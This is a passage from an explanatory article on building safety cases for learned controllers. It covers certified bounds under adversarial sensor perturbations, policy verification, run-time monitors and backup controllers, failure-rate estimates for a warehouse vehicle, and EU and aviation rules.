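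Newer methods bound the return that the agent actually earns. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before the policy receives it. An attack that shifts the observation then only shifts the centre of the noise, and the shifted and unshifted noise overlap. An attack of total size $\epsilon$ can change the probability of any outcome by at most

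$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If returns range from 0 to 1, the average return cannot fall by more than this amount. Suppose a policy averages 0.9 with the noise but without an attack. Its guaranteed return is 0.52 when $\epsilon = \sigma$ and 0.22 when $\epsilon = 2\sigma$. At $4\sigma$ the guarantee is worthless. Li and colleagues solve an optimisation problem to get the best bound they can, but their bounds also shrink as the budget grows.

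The tests covered Lunar Lander, the pole-balancing task CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. The bounds come from a sample of episodes, so they hold with 99% confidence rather than certainty. Policies trained to avoid risk usually had better bounds, up to a point. In the maintenance problem, a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its condition is less likely to change the decision. An overly cautious policy repairs the machine so often that the costs outweigh this benefit.

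The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that justifies this when the attacker has a single budget for the whole episode. But a sensor's specification allows an error in every reading. In the braking example, errors of 3 centimetres in each of 200 readings, or ten seconds of driving, add up to $3\sqrt{200} \approx 42$ centimetres in the Euclidean norm, which such methods commonly use. To keep $\epsilon$ no larger than $\sigma$, the developers would have to add 42 centimetres of noise to every distance reading, which is more than the vehicle's safety margin.

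Other tools check a policy's decisions directly. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini give the example of a robot that must never drive forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. An exact tool either proves that the policy obeys this rule for every reading within the sensor noise or finds a reading that makes the policy break it, whereas an attack can miss such a reading.

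Exact tools are hard to use on large networks because the time they need can grow exponentially with network size. Marzari and colleagues compared methods on fully connected networks for small tasks, such as CartPole and aircraft collision avoidance. On one aircraft benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that led to unsafe actions. Approximate methods mapped about 90% of those inputs in 0.3 to 13 seconds.

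Most of these tools check one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate. Checking whole episodes requires a model of how the world responds, and no standard benchmarks exist for this kind of checking. Policies that have memory or use transformers are even harder to check. For now, proofs are realistic for a small braking network but not for a model that controls a robot from camera images.

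### Monitors and backup controllers

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty if they don't need to prove anything about the network. A *run-time monitor* checks the system while it operates and hands control to a simpler backup when it predicts danger. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes several such designs. In the *Simplex architecture*, an unverified controller runs until the monitor predicts a loss of safety, then a certified controller takes over. A *shield* rejects or replaces individual actions that would break a safety rule.

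For the warehouse vehicle, the monitor can be one line of arithmetic. It applies the brakes, whatever the network has decided, as soon as the measured distance $d$ satisfies

$$d - \epsilon_d \le (v + \epsilon_v)(\tau + \Delta) + \frac{(v+\epsilon_v)^2}{2b}.$$

Here $v$ is now the measured speed, $\epsilon_d$ and $\epsilon_v$ are the specified sensor errors, and $\Delta = 0.05$ seconds is the time between readings. At a measured speed of 2 metres per second, the monitor brakes at 1.39 metres. If the sensors and brakes meet their specifications, the vehicle cannot hit a stationary obstacle in its path, even if an attacker controls every decision the network makes.

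The safety case now depends on the sensors, the brakes, the grip of the floor and a very short program, all of which engineers know how to test. Attacks on the network are still useful because they show how often the monitor may have to step in. Attacks on the whole vehicle test the remaining assumptions. For example, testers could look for objects that the distance sensor does not detect.

This solution depends on having a safe backup action. A warehouse vehicle can simply stop, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash by stopping. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a walking robot may fall over if its motors cut out mid-step.

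When no simple backup exists, developers may train one. Xiong and colleagues trained one network to detect dangerous states and another to recover from them. The defence succeeded in 96.4% of cases for a simulated F-16 and in 82.6% to 100% for the other systems. But developers who rely on this defence in a safety case have to justify two more learned networks, both of which learned from the attacks that the researchers had found. Marzari and colleagues similarly say that learned safety certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

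A guarantee can also cover the wrong property. Malaniya and colleagues switch between a learned policy and a backup controller that provably reaches a goal and stays there. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the combined system does the same. Their method needs no model of the system, and it reached the goal at the highest possible rate in tests on four simulated tasks. But it does not detect or prevent violations of safety limits, so a vehicle could hit something on its way to the goal without contradicting the proof.

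### From local robustness to a failure rate

Neither a proof about single readings nor a successful attack gives a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues, whose definition of failure probability appeared at the start, developed a way to connect such results to a failure rate for image classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, each with a single right answer. For each cell, they estimate how often its inputs occur in use and what share of those inputs the network gets wrong. They then multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products to get the failure probability, as in the earlier formula for $\lambda$.

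Dong and colleagues built this kind of estimate into templates for safety arguments and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles.

We can apply the same calculation to the braking controller, with invented numbers and far fewer cells than a real estimate would need.

| Situation | Share of decisions | Wrong decisions within it | Wrong decisions per million overall |
|---|---|---|---|
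| Clear aisle | 98% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.98 |
| Pallet ahead | 1.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19 |
| Person stepping out | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 |

About 90% of the wrong decisions happen when a person steps out, although only one decision in a thousand is made in this situation. An attack in the clear aisle would show that the network can go wrong there, but that finding would hardly change the total number of wrong decisions expected. Developers would gain more from measuring the network's errors around people or checking how often people really step out.

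The total is about 11 wrong decisions per million, or about 0.8 an hour at 72,000 decisions an hour. Most are harmless because the vehicle corrects them at the next reading. To claim less than one collision per 10,000 hours, the developers would have to show that less than one in about 8,000 wrong decisions leads to a collision. A count of wrong decisions cannot show this, so they would also need simulations or tests of whole journeys.

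The method becomes much harder to apply with more inputs. The vehicle in Imrie and colleagues' example has 48 sensor readings. Dividing each into just ten ranges would give $10^{48}$ cells, so developers would have to estimate most of them from samples or from a compressed description of the inputs. The result also depends on the operational profile. If people step out ten times as often as expected, the estimated rate of wrong decisions rises about ninefold.

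### What standards and law require

Guidance on safety cases is more developed for supervised learning than for reinforcement learning. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, takes developers through six stages, from defining the safety requirements to deployment, and produces part of the safety argument at each. Imrie and colleagues' *AMLAS-RL* adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. Because an agent generates its own training data, developers write plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of assembling fixed datasets. Imrie and colleagues recommend targeted tests of potentially unsafe situations, but their example, which involves a vehicle, does not include an attack on its observations.

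For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) also calls for developers to organise their evidence into an assurance argument. It covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence, including robustness testing, that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain. It wants this evidence clearly linked to the aviation safety assessment. EASA's current guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. The proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace reports that the agency's first proposal for formal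 rules covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must make their systems resilient to errors and faults, for example with backup plans. They must also take suitable measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not set a perturbation budget or an acceptable failure rate.

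These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

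Article 15 will apply only indirectly to many learned controllers. Cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group. The European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, so the warehouse vehicle's developers would look to those rules. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A network meant to prevent collisions would fit this definition, but one that only chooses efficient routes would not.

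### Is this kind of assurance attainable?

The argument against trusting a large learned controller with lives is that developers can't get enough evidence to justify it. Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures of large aircraft systems to be extremely improbable, which usually means less than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Proofs don't yet work for large networks, and attackers usually find a failure if they try hard enough. Marzari and colleagues add that worst-case methods tend either to miss rare failures over long periods or to greatly overestimate them.

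People who think assurance is attainable reply that a safety case is about the whole system, which can be far more reliable than the network alone. Suppose the warehouse network makes a dangerous decision once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them. The vehicle then has one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To support the monitor's figure, developers would need about 3,000 successful interventions in a row, which would take 300,000 hours of normal use. Testers could use attacks to provoke dangerous decisions much faster. This may be the best use of attacks in a safety case, provided that the provoked situations are at least as hard for the monitor as the natural ones.

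The pessimists seem right about large networks on their own, and the optimists seem right about machines with a simple, independent way to reach safety. The hard cases are machines whose monitor needs to interpret the scene. A distance sensor can detect an obstacle in the warehouse vehicle's path. A driverless car also has to recognise that a row of cones closes a lane, and if its monitor relies on a neural network to do that, the safety case has to cover that network too.
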